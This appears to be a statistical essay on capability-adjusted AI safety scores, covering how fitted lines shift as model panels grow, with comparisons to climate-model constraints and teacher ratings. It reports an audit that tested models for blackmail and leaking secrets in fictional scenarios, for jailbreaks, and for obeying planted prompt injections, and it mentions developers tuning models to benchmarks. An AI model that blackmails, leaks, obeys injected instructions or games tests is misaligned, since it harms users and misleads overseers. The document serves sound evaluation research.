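Adjusted scores from different editions of a panel have different zero points. Suppose model A's developer published an adjusted score of +6 for it before the new model was added. The developer then scores model A's successor, which has a capability of 80 and a safety score of 83, on the new line without adding it to the panel. The successor's adjusted score is +2.1, which looks like a decline of almost 4 points.

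Comparing the published scores mixes the change in the model with the change in the line. Scoring both models on the same line removes that error, but the result still depends on which line is used, because the successor is more capable than model A. On the old line, model A scores +6 and its successor +8, an improvement of 2 points. On the new line, they score +1.9 and +2.1, almost no change.

A panel also can't show whether the industry is getting safer for its capability, since the average residual is zero in every edition. If new models are all safer than old ones of the same capability, refitting moves the line up and lowers the old models' adjusted scores. Freezing the panel would keep the zero point in place, but it has drawbacks too. SAS, whose software estimates how much American schools and teachers raise their students' test results, cautions that a similar choice, measuring growth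 against a fixed base year, assumes that test scores mean the same thing from one year to the next. That assumption might not hold for a safety benchmark if later models had seen its questions in training.

### When revision is learning

One reply is that estimates should change when new data arrive. A safety norm based on 25 models is normally better than one based on 24, and refusing to update it would mean keeping a known error. The invented example supports this. If the true scatter is 8 points, adding the new model lowers the standard error of the line at a capability of 70 from 3.7 points to 3.1.

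The argument holds if the line has a stable relation to converge on. Pollock explains that when the true coefficients are constant, each new prediction error has less effect than the last and the estimates approach a limit. Under the usual regression assumptions, the prediction errors are also independent of one another and average zero, so nobody should be able to predict whether the next model will raise or lower the line.

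An analyst can check whether new frontier models keep landing on the same side of the line fitted to their predecessors. If the models were independent and the line were stable and correctly shaped, five in a row would land on the same side with a probability of 1 in 16. Such a run could mean that safety training has improved and the whole relation has moved. It could also mean that the true relation is curved, so a straight line keeps missing in the same direction at the top of the capability range. If all five models came from one developer, the run might only reflect that developer's caution.

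Econometricians have formal versions of this check. The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975, adds up the standardised prediction errors in order of arrival and rejects a constant relation if the running total crosses a boundary. The usual boundaries are approximations that improve with sample size, so they are less reliable with a few dozen models. Harvey and Collier's test checks whether the average standardised error differs from zero, and it has an exact distribution even in small samples if the errors are normal. With 24 models it has 21 degrees of freedom, which is enough to detect a large drift but not a slight one.

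If the relation between capability and safety scores has changed, a line fitted to old and new models together falls somewhere between the old and new relations and is wrong for both. An analyst can instead drop the oldest model whenever a new one arrives, which Pollock calls a rolling regression. But the number of models then never grows, so the line keeps shifting without gaining the precision that made revising it worthwhile.

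The defence also assumes that the new model is representative of the models the line is meant to describe. A small model released to improve a flagship's adjusted score changes the line as much as one released in good faith with the same scores, but it provides no information about the norm.

Revising a score after a new model is added is easier to defend if the earlier score was reported with its uncertainty. Model A's adjusted score falls from +6 to +1.9 when the new model is added, but its original 95% interval ran from −1.6 to +13.6, so +1.9 was already plausible. The new interval runs from −4.9 to +8.7. Neither interval establishes that model A is safer than the norm for its capability. A reader who had seen the first interval would therefore have little to revise, while one who had seen only the +6 would have taken model A to be clearly above the norm.

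## How far have estimates moved when real panels grew?

Adding a new model moves the fitted line, which changes older models' adjusted scores. The invented panel shows the arithmetic, but panels that researchers have enlarged are better evidence of how large the changes are in practice. Wang and colleagues reported their correlations at several stages as their panel grew. Climate scientists, who also fit lines to a few dozen related models, have rechecked many of their relations on a new generation of models.

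### An audit that grew in stages

Wang and colleagues asked whether a single safety benchmark is enough for choosing a model to run as an agent. They started with 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Besides R-Judge and AgentHarm, they used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test whether a model obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. Only 18 models had usable results on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, and five had results on AgentDojo.

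They compared these benchmarks with three other tests. The first measured success on 40 retail tasks. The second, a misalignment test, recorded how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third, a jailbreak test, put 50 forbidden prompts into three formats designed to get around refusals. For the capability score, they gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions instead of relying on the developers' figures.

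The audit adjusted for capability using ranks, which limit the influence of one extreme score but don't give each model an adjusted score in points. It therefore shows how relationships between tests changed as the panel grew, and only indirectly how far any one model's adjusted score would have moved.

The panel grew twice in July 2026. Six of the eight candidates in the first batch received a capability score, as did 14 of the 17 in the second. Wang and colleagues excluded the others for technical reasons, such as unusable answers or endless reasoning, not because of their safety results. The final panel had 41 models from 12 developers, 40 of them with a misalignment score. Wang and colleagues did not run the new models on the tests that require tools, so they could recalculate only some of the original correlations.

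| Scores compared | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.45 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

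### A trade-off that disappeared

In a panel of seven models, those that were good at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, so there seemed to be a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When the panel grew to 18 models, the correlation between the two scores was almost exactly zero.

Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Chance would produce correlations that large about as often if the two scores were unrelated, so finding one in a panel of seven is weak evidence of a relationship. Even with the larger panel, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

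The drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to attribute to chance. If specificity and MMLU were unrelated, nine independent models would produce a correlation of 0.85 less than 1% of the time. But the nine were the first models tested, not a random sample. The earlier correlation may also have used MMLU scores reported by developers, which Wang and colleagues later replaced with their own measurements.

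The most relevant estimate is the capability-adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety. A positive value would mean that R-Judge predicts misalignment better than capability alone does. The correlation was +0.41 for the 18 models with results on all the main tests and +0.37 for all 20 original models with the necessary scores. Adding five new models lowered it to +0.23.

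Wang and colleagues had planned to stop this line of work if the estimate fell below 0.30, so they didn't run R-Judge on the second batch. Such stopping rules tend to leave the final estimate too low, because the panel stops growing when a batch happens to pull the estimate down. The starting value was probably too high, since researchers are more likely to follow up a correlation that happens to look large.

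The choice of R-Judge score changed the estimate more than adding models did. For the same 18 models, the adjusted correlation was +0.41 with specificity, +0.19 with balanced accuracy and −0.46 with recall (the share of unsafe records that a model labels unsafe). None of the three correlations was statistically significant.

### Capability and misalignment

Among the first 21 models, more capable models tended to do worse on the misalignment test, with a correlation of −0.45. The correlation was +0.54 among the next six models and +0.01 among the 13 added after them. It was +0.07 across all 19 new models, and adding them to the original 21 moved the overall correlation to −0.16.

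A change of this size would matter for adjusted scores. Misalignment scores had a standard deviation of 26 points on a 100-point scale. As a rough conversion, if we treat the rank correlations as Pearson correlations, moving from −0.45 to −0.16 would lower the adjusted score of a model two standard deviations above average capability by about 15 points. Models this capable are the ones people most want to assess.

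Before testing the second batch, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation for the whole panel would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with a 95% interval that excluded −0.44, the original estimate before they recalculated the capability scale. The whole-panel estimate of −0.16 was in the predicted range, but its interval (−0.54 to +0.22) included −0.44. The interval for the change in the correlation (−0.25 to +0.78) included zero.

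The pooled figure includes the 21 models that prompted the follow-up, so it isn't independent confirmation. Comparing the old and new models as separate groups avoids that overlap but doesn't settle whether the relation changed. If both groups followed the same relation and all the models were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between −0.45 and +0.07 would still appear about 12% of the time. Detecting a real change of that size 80% of the time would take about 57 independent models in each group.

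A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the weaker correlation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged panel, matching the original panel's mix of developers, the median correlation was −0.17. The remaining explanations include sampling error and a real difference between generations of models, perhaps because newer safety training works better on capable models. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Wang and colleagues also planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and there is no outside record of when they wrote down their predictions.

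Some relationships weakened as the panel grew, but the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The interval for that change, from −0.14 to +0.69, also includes zero.

One finding from the original panel had looked much more secure. For the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at retail tasks and −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference between the two correlations had the same sign in every random subset of ten models that Wang and colleagues drew. But these subsets contain only models already in the panel, so they can't show how new models will behave. Among the 19 new models, the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was close to zero. Nobody knows whether the correlation with retail success changed too, because the new models were not tested on retail tasks.

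### Could noisy tests explain the changes?

If a safety test gave erratic scores, correlations could change from one panel to the next for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues checked this by splitting each test's questions into random halves, scoring every model on both halves and correlating the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full test from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

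$$\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Reliability, estimated from the correlation between two halves of a test, was at least 0.96 for every test with enough questions to split. AgentHarm has only 44 harmful tasks, but its halves correlated at 0.93, which gives a reliability of 0.96 for the whole test. When Wang and colleagues redrew the questions at random, the new ranking of models correlated at 0.97 or more with the original on every such test. A model in the top quarter stayed there between 79% and 96% of the time, depending on the test.

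These tests would therefore rank the same models in nearly the same order with a different sample of similar questions. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain why the trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared with seven models and vanished with 18.

The misalignment test was less reliable. It had only two kinds of scenario, blackmail and leaking, and some models that avoided one kind of misconduct were prone to the other. Scores on the two correlated at 0.54, which gives a reliability of 0.70 after the correction. That reliability shrinks correlations with other scores by about 16%, which would turn a true correlation of −0.54 into −0.45. Unreliability could not turn −0.54 into +0.07 unless the test were far less reliable for the new models than for the old ones.

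Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each test, so none of these figures includes variation between runs.

### Six developers, six different relationships

The enlarged panel had at least four models from each of six developers. Wang and colleagues correlated capability with the two kinds of safety separately for each developer's models.

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
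|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

For misalignment, the correlations ranged from −1.00 to +0.71 and averaged −0.14 when weighted by the number of models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, more capable models were generally safer on both tests. More capable Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

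Chance could produce much of this variation. A correlation of −1.00 means that Mistral's four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on capability and misalignment safety. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated scores would have a 1 in 12 chance of giving a correlation of exactly +1 or −1.

There is stronger evidence that developers differ in their general level of safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from the seven developers with at least three each. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining differences in misalignment rank and 57% in jailbreak rank. For example, o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but their misalignment scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 out of 1. Such gaps may partly reflect abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't measure, so they aren't necessarily due to company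 policy.

These shares roughly approximate the within-developer correlation needed to calculate an effective number of models. Earlier examples assumed a correlation of 0.5, which falls between the audit's values. With the audit's values, the 33 models give about as much information about an average as 14 independent models would on misalignment and 10 would on jailbreaks.

### A dispute over which models to include

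The choice of models was already in dispute when Ren and colleagues published their correlations between capability and safety benchmarks. Some of the team discussed it with readers in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied their paper. One reader objected that the correlations reflect AI's progress to date more than the benchmarks themselves, since newer models have tended to be more capable and to have had more safety training.

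The same reader pointed out that the correlations could change direction. For example, the negative correlation on WMDP would turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing more models with special safety training.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks, and said the paper did not claim they would persist in more capable models or those with new safety techniques. The author saw them as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that greater capability won't solve. A footnote to the post gives an example of change, in which scores on a version of the truthfulness test TruthfulQA appeared less closely related to scale among weaker models than among the stronger ones available by then.

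The author also thought that the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even for models from a single family. That restriction would address the objection, because safety training would differ less between the weaker and stronger models, but it would leave very small panels. Wang and colleagues had between four and eight models for each of the six developers in their table, and the correlations spanned almost the whole range from −1 to +1.

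### Emergent constraints in climate science

Climate scientists have a few dozen large computer models of the Earth's climate, many of which share code. The models give different estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C among models in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6).

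To narrow this range, researchers look for emergent constraints, which are relations across climate models between something scientists can observe today and something they want to predict. For example, models in which low clouds respond strongly to sea temperature may also have high climate sensitivity. Researchers fit a line to the models, usually by least squares, and use it to estimate sensitivity from the real-world observation.

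Most well-known constraints came from the previous generation of models, CMIP5, so researchers could use CMIP6 to test them on new models. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 constraints on up to 28 models from CMIP5 and 42 from CMIP6. Eight were statistically significant in CMIP5, but only three of those remained significant in CMIP6, even though a larger panel makes a relation of the same strength easier to detect. Two others were significant only in CMIP6.

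Five constraints passed in CMIP6, where chance alone would usually produce one or none, so some of these relations are probably real. But they were much weaker than the original studies had implied. The range of climate sensitivity that each constraint allowed was 51% wider on average in CMIP6, partly because sensitivity varied more among the new models. Schlund and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which only one of five constraints from older model generations held in CMIP5.

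Constraints on other features of the climate have done better. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) tested two relations about how melting snow and sea ice make the Earth's surface absorb more sunlight. The snow relation was as strong as before, and the sea ice relation was slightly weaker. *Do Emergent Constraints on Carbon Cycle Feedbacks hold in CMIP6?* (Zechlau, Schlund and colleagues, 2022) found that one of two constraints on how plants and soils take up carbon held.

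Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, retested three relations about winds and rainfall. Two were still present, but one of them no longer narrowed the forecast because the new models simulated the present-day climate better.

| Retest on CMIP6 | Relations tested | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Schlund and colleagues, those significant in CMIP5 | 8 | 3 |
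| Simpson and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| Thackeray and colleagues | 2 | 2 |
| Zechlau and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

About half of the relations held, though the four groups used different standards. The snow relation may have held because it links two versions of one process, snow melting each spring and snow melting as the climate warms. The closest parallel among safety benchmarks would be a test like BBQ, where weaker reasoning directly causes some failures.

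### Why the climate relations weakened

Some of the original relations were probably coincidences. Climate models produce so many variables that a researcher who keeps looking will find a few that correlate with climate sensitivity by chance. *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* (Nowack and Watson-Parris, 2025) cites this as a likely reason that several constraints weakened or vanished, and recommends testing every proposed constraint on models not used to find it. Capability adjustment is less prone to this problem if the analyst chooses one capability score and one safety benchmark in advance. The climate record may then overstate how often a relation between capability and safety will fail.

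Adding models could weaken a relation even when they came from the same generation. Schlund and colleagues examined a constraint based on how low clouds over the ocean change with the seasons. It explained 38% of the variance in climate sensitivity among 15 CMIP5 models used in the original study. When they added 11 models from the same generation, it explained only 5%. In the next generation, CMIP6, it explained 62%, more than any other constraint they tested. An analyst with only the 26 CMIP5 models would have had good reason to discard it. Schlund and colleagues suggest such studies may commonly use too few models.

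A correlation can also weaken while the fitted line stays the same. Simpson and colleagues found that the position of the southern jet stream, a band of strong winds, explained about 61% of the variance in its predicted shift in CMIP5 but only 25% in CMIP6. The slopes and intercepts agreed within their uncertainty, and the CMIP5 line still predicted about 32% of the variance among the new models. The correlation weakened mainly because the new models placed the present-day jet at more similar latitudes. Similarly, a weaker correlation between capability and safety would not prove that the line had moved, because the new models might just be closer together in capability.

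For one constraint, researchers have evidence that the relation itself changed. Under a simplified theory of the climate, models whose temperature fluctuates more from year to year should have higher sensitivity, provided that the strength of random weather noise is unrelated to sensitivity. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, found that the correlation between fluctuation and sensitivity fell from 0.66 in 15 CMIP5 models to 0.31 in 33 CMIP6 models. The correlation between noise and sensitivity was −0.09 in CMIP5 and −0.58 in CMIP6. When they allowed for the noise, they found the expected relation in both generations.

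The small number of models limits even this evidence. With 15 independent models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.09 runs from about −0.58 to +0.44, so CMIP5 may have had a link between noise and sensitivity that went undetected. Williamson and colleagues could at least use an equation to identify which assumption to check, but analysts who relate safety to capability have no such equation.

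The same constraint also gave different results within CMIP6, depending on which models and years researchers included. Schlund and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.1, while Williamson and colleagues found 0.31. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reports 0.40 from 23 models.

Zhao and Zhang used residuals in much the same way as Wang and colleagues. They adjusted each model's climate sensitivity for temperature fluctuation, did the same for its estimated warming 55 years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, and correlated the residuals. The correlation was 0.15 in 18 CMIP5 models and 0.59 in the 23 CMIP6 models. They conclude that the 55-year warming provides some of the information missing from the weakened constraint. Taken alone, the CMIP6 correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003),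 but the difference between the generations is less certain. With so few models, a gap that large would appear about one time in seven even if the true correlation had not changed.

Shared code further reduces the number of independent climate models. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that these regressions assume independent models. It also notes that many of the cloud calculations in CMIP6 were new, which makes CMIP6 a fairer test for constraints involving clouds. Simpson and colleagues call CMIP6 only a partial test, because 22 of its models have direct predecessors in CMIP5. New AI models raise the same problem when they come from developers already in the panel, and all six developers in Wang and colleagues' table were in the original panel.

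## Why can more test questions not remove this error?

Wang and colleagues' tests would rank the same models in nearly the same order with a new sample of questions, but several correlations between the test scores changed when new models were added to the panel. Scoring each model precisely was not enough to estimate those correlations precisely. Capability-adjusted scores have the same weakness, because each model's score depends on the other models in the panel as well as on the questions.

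### Splitting the error in two

Suppose an analyst scores a new model against a line fitted to a panel of other models. The analyst wants the model's real distance from the population line, but the estimate also includes noise from the test items and error in the fitted line.

Line error arises because the panel's models lie off the population line. Some of that distance is real, since some models are safer than others of the same capability. The rest is item noise in the panel's own scores. If the real distances have variance $\tau^2$ and the item noise in each score has variance $\nu^2$, the measured scatter has variance $\tau^2+\nu^2$. For independent models, the error in the new model's adjusted score has variance

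$$\nu^2 + g\,(\tau^2+\nu^2), \qquad g = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_0$ is the new model's capability. The first term is its own item noise and the second is line error.

The variance $\nu^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions halves the item noise $\nu$. With unlimited questions, $\nu^2$ would fall to zero, but $g\tau^2$ would remain. This term falls only if the panel has more models, if their capabilities cover a wider range, or if models of equal capability really differ less in safety. More answers from the same 24 models measure their scores more precisely but don't show how a different set of 24 would have scored.

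The formula treats item noise as independent between models, so it slightly overstates the error when they all answer the same questions. If unusually hard questions lower every score by 2 points, they also lower the line by 2 points. This shift cancels out of the adjusted score, leaving only the noise that differs between models.

### A new model at a capability of 80

In the invented panel, $g$ is 0.417 at a capability of 80 and the scatter is 8 points. Suppose each safety score has item noise of 3 points, roughly the figure in Miller's illustration for a benchmark of 164 questions. Item noise then supplies 9 of the 64 units of variance in the scatter, and real differences between models supply the other 55. The standard error of the new model's adjusted score is

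$$\sqrt{9 + 0.417 \times 64} = 6.0 \text{ points}.$$

The table shows how much this error would shrink with more questions or more models. The larger panels of models have the same average capability and typical spread as the original panel.

| Change | Item noise in the new model's score | Line error | Standard error of the adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited questions for the new model only | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
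| Four times as many questions for every model | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited questions for every model | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 48 models, same questions | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 96 models, same questions | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 96 models, unlimited questions | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Giving every model unlimited questions would reduce the standard error by only a fifth. Doubling the number of models in the panel while keeping the existing test would reduce it slightly more. Even if all 24 models' scores were measured without error, the 95% interval for the new model's adjusted score would extend almost 10 points on each side.

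A wider range of capability would also reduce the error. If the 24 models were typically 20 points from the average capability score instead of 10, the standard error with unlimited questions would fall from 4.8 to 2.7. But the extra range would have to come mostly from weaker models, which may have a different relation between capability and safety.

More questions help more for a model near the middle of the panel. At average capability, the standard error is 3.4 points with the existing test and would fall to 1.5 if every model answered unlimited questions. The two kinds of error are equal at a capability of about 65. At higher capabilities, line error is larger.

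### The split on a real test

Wang and colleagues estimated the item noise for most of their tests. On the misalignment test, it was typically 4.0 points and at most 5.0, while the models' scores had a standard deviation of 26 points. Capability explained little of that variation across the 40 models, so the scatter around a line fitted to scores against capability would also be about 26 points.

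Putting these figures into the formula gives a line error of about 4 points at average capability, the same size as the item noise. For a model two standard deviations above average, the line error is about 9 points. Unlimited questions for every model would reduce the standard error of that model's adjusted score only from 9.9 points to 9.0. On the jailbreak test, where item noise was typically 2.3 points, the standard error would go from 9.6 to 9.3. These results are rough because the calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations and the models as independent.

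The misalignment test also shows that a large number of questions can be misleading. Its 100 decisions came from only two kinds of scenario, so another 100 of the same kinds would not show how a model behaves in a third. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) argues that the precision of evaluations in general depends on how many sources the problems come from as well as on how many problems there are. The design effect applies to both related questions and related models.

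### A similar limit when an AI model grades the answers

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found an error with the same structure in benchmarks where a language model, called a judge, grades the answers. Different judges grade different systems more generously. If this disagreement has variance $\sigma_{sj}^2$, averaging over $n_j$ judges leaves an error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j},$$

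which does not depend on the number of questions.

Anand measured the effect on 350,000 judgments by nine judges. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30 questions. On MT-Bench, another set of open-ended prompts, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60 no matter how many questions it graded. The limit rose to just under 0.80 when Anand included only the six current-generation judges.

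This limit is easier to raise than the one on adjusted safety scores, because an analyst can usually run a second judge, but a second panel of frontier models may not exist. This limit also rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers side by side instead of grading them separately.

AgentHarm and Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test both use AI judges, so their scores may contain this error as well as item noise. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more questions, prompt wordings and repeat runs reduces the error from each of those sources, but the effect of a scoring method shrinks only if the analyst averages over several methods.

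### What fresh questions do cure

Adding questions works when comparing two models of equal capability, because the line cancels out. If each score has independent item noise of 3 points, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, which enough questions would reduce almost to zero.

More questions would also help more if item noise were larger than analysts think. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true item noise in the invented panel were 6 points instead of 3, the standard error at a capability of 80 would be 7.9 points, and unlimited questions for every model would reduce it to 3.4. The actual reduction could be smaller, because some of the unreported error may come from prompt wording or judges rather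 than from the choice of questions.

New questions can also correct for leaked answers. If a model saw a safety test during training, its safety score may be too high, and adding questions from the same leaked set would not fix this. A leaked capability test can make the adjusted safety score too low when safety rises with capability. In the invented panel, inflating a model's capability score by 10 points raises its predicted safety score by 5 and so lowers its adjusted score by 5.

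Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on the answers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can optimize for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and that some evaluation platforms are also training platforms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, suggests pairing fixed benchmarks with refreshed and adversarial tests.

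But replacing the questions can make the panel smaller, because models that developers have withdrawn cannot take the new test. If only 12 of the 24 models could take it, with the same average and spread of capability, the line error at a capability of 80 would rise from 5.2 points to 7.3. Leaked answers would no longer affect the new scores, but the adjusted score would be less certain.

### How a noisy capability score flattens the line

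Noise in the safety scores makes the slope less certain without biasing it, but noise in the capability scores makes the slope systematically too shallow, an effect called attenuation.

The fitted slope is the covariance of capability and safety divided by the variance of capability. Random noise in a capability score is unrelated to safety, so on average it leaves the covariance unchanged. But it spreads the capability scores out, which increases the variance in the denominator. If true capability has variance $V$ and the noise has variance $U$, the fitted slope is, in a large panel, about

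$$\frac{V}{V+U}$$

times the true slope. This fraction is the reliability of the capability score.

Suppose the capability scores in the invented panel had noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their total variance is 100, so noise would account for 25 and the reliability would be 0.75. The fitted slope of 0.5 would then imply a true slope of about 0.67. A model with a true capability of 80 and typical safety for that capability would score 80 on the safety test, where the fitted line predicts 75. Its adjusted score would average +5, although it is no safer than other models of its capability. On a test where safety falls with capability, the same error would make highly capable models look less safe than they are.

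Four times as many capability questions would halve the noise and reduce the error at a capability of 80 from 5 points to about 1.5. Adding more models does not help, because the estimated slope converges to the flattened value.

The effect was probably small in Wang and colleagues' panel. Item noise on GPQA was typically 3.3 points, and the standard deviation between models was 18.2, so noise made up only about 3% of the variance. The share was almost the same on MMLU. The problem grows when the panel is limited to similar models. If the standard deviation on GPQA were half as large, noise would make up 13% of the variance.

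An analyst could instead divide the slope by its estimated reliability. With a reliability of 0.75, this would remove the bias but raise the standard error of the slope from 0.16 to 0.22. The correction is also unstable when there are too few observations to estimate the reliability well. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applied the equivalent correction for correlations, which divides by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, to two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1, the maximum possible value.

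Li and Ni therefore propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. In their simulations with a reliability of 0.2, this rule ruled out correction 94% of the time with 20 observations and 12% of the time with 500. Capability scores are usually far more reliable than that, but the number of models in a panel is closer to 20 than to 500.

More questions can't fix a capability score that leaves out a relevant ability. Another thousand questions like those in MMLU and GPQA would still not measure planning or tool use. Wang and colleagues piloted a test of whether models can call software functions, but found that its scores rewarded strict syntax.

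### Teachers have the opposite shortage

Schools have long used a similar adjustment to rate teachers. A teacher's value-added score measures how much better or worse pupils do than their earlier results and other characteristics predict. To calculate it, an analyst fits a regression to pupils' test scores and averages the residuals over the teacher's class.

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) used 7.6 million test results from 1.37 million pupils in a large American school district. The pupils were in 391,487 classrooms, with an average of 27 in each. Although the prediction is based on a very large sample, each teacher's score for a year may come from a single class.

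| | Teacher value-added score | Capability-adjusted safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the prediction | Millions of pupils' results | A few dozen models |
| Data on the individual being rated | About 27 pupils per class | Often hundreds of questions |
| Remedy for the main shortage | More pupils and more classes per teacher | More models |

In their figures for middle-school mathematics, the error from the fitted line is much smaller than the noise from differences between pupils. Teachers' effects had a standard deviation of 0.134, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Differences between pupils would add noise of about 0.09 to the average of a 27-pupil class. Chetty and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each subject and school level. Even if each regression had only a quarter of the classrooms, and each classroom counted as one observation, the error in a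 simple fitted line would be about 0.002 for a class three standard deviations from the average. A capability of 80 is equally far from the average in the invented panel.

Teachers' scores can vary widely from year to year even when the prediction is well estimated. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher's results in consecutive years correlated at between 0.23 and 0.48, depending on the subject and school level. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) reports correlations for mathematics teachers in five Florida districts, generally between 0.2 and 0.5 in elementary schools and between 0.3 and 0.7 in middle schools. With a correlation of 0.3, only about a third of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year would be there the next, and a tenth would be in the top fifth.

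McCaffrey and colleagues attributed 30% to 60% of the variation in teachers' scores to noise in pupils' results, which more pupils would reduce. The rest included real differences between teachers and changes from year to year, such as the effect of one disruptive pupil on a whole class. A larger class would not remove these yearly changes, but averaging two years of scores made them much more stable. More data about a teacher can therefore make that teacher's score more reliable. An AI developer can easily collect more data about its own model, but this leaves the line almost as uncertain as before.

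An analyst might copy the teachers' method by fitting the line to individual answers instead of each model's average score. With about 270 questions and 24 models, that would give almost 6,500 observations. Standard software would treat them as independent and report an error in the line of 1.9 points at a capability of 80, instead of 5.2. Adding more questions would appear to reduce that error to zero.

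The smaller figure would be wrong because all of a model's answers share that model's real distance from the line, and there are still only 24 distances and 24 capability scores. Pupils in the same class also share influences, but there are hundreds of thousands of classes. Pupils with the same teacher also have different earlier results, so Chetty and colleagues could estimate the effect of those results by comparing classmates. A model has only one capability score, so we can't estimate the effect of capability by comparing its answers to different questions.

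### When a few dozen models are enough

Even a small panel can locate the line accurately if the models lie very close to it. Line error is proportional to the scatter, so reducing the scatter from 8 points to 2 would reduce the line error at a capability of 80 from 5.2 points to 1.3. If the scatter is small enough, a few dozen models are sufficient to estimate a model's adjusted score to within a fixed number of points.

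The condition is hard to meet for the most capable models. Estimating the line's height at a capability of 80 to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, would require a scatter of about 2.2 points in the invented panel. With the same overall spread in safety scores as now, capability and safety would have to correlate at about 0.97 instead of 0.55.

Even two capability tests do not necessarily meet that standard with each other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line to predict GPQA scores from scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, across 34 frontier models. The correlation was 0.72 and the scatter around the line was 8.2 points. Typical item noise for GPQA was 3.3 points in Wang and colleagues' audit, which would account for only about a sixth of the scatter's variance.

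The line's slope is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a slope of 0.513 with a 95% interval of ±0.08, but its correlation and number of models imply an interval of about ±0.18. The published ±0.08 is close to one standard error.

A small scatter also doesn't make it easier to rank models that differ by typical amounts. With perfect safety scores, the line error at a capability of 80 is 65% of the typical real distance from the line, whether that distance is 8 points or 1, because the error shrinks along with the differences between models. A few dozen models are enough to identify a new model that is much farther from the line than the others. In the invented panel, the new model would have to depart from the line by about 1.3 times the real scatter at a capability of 80, and 0.4 times at average capability.

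When models fall close to the line, as some image classifiers have, more questions do help. If the real scatter were 1 point and item noise were still 3 points, the standard error of the new model's adjusted score would be 3.6 points, almost all of it from item noise. Unlimited questions for every model would reduce it to 0.6 points. The new model would still have to belong to the population that the line describes.

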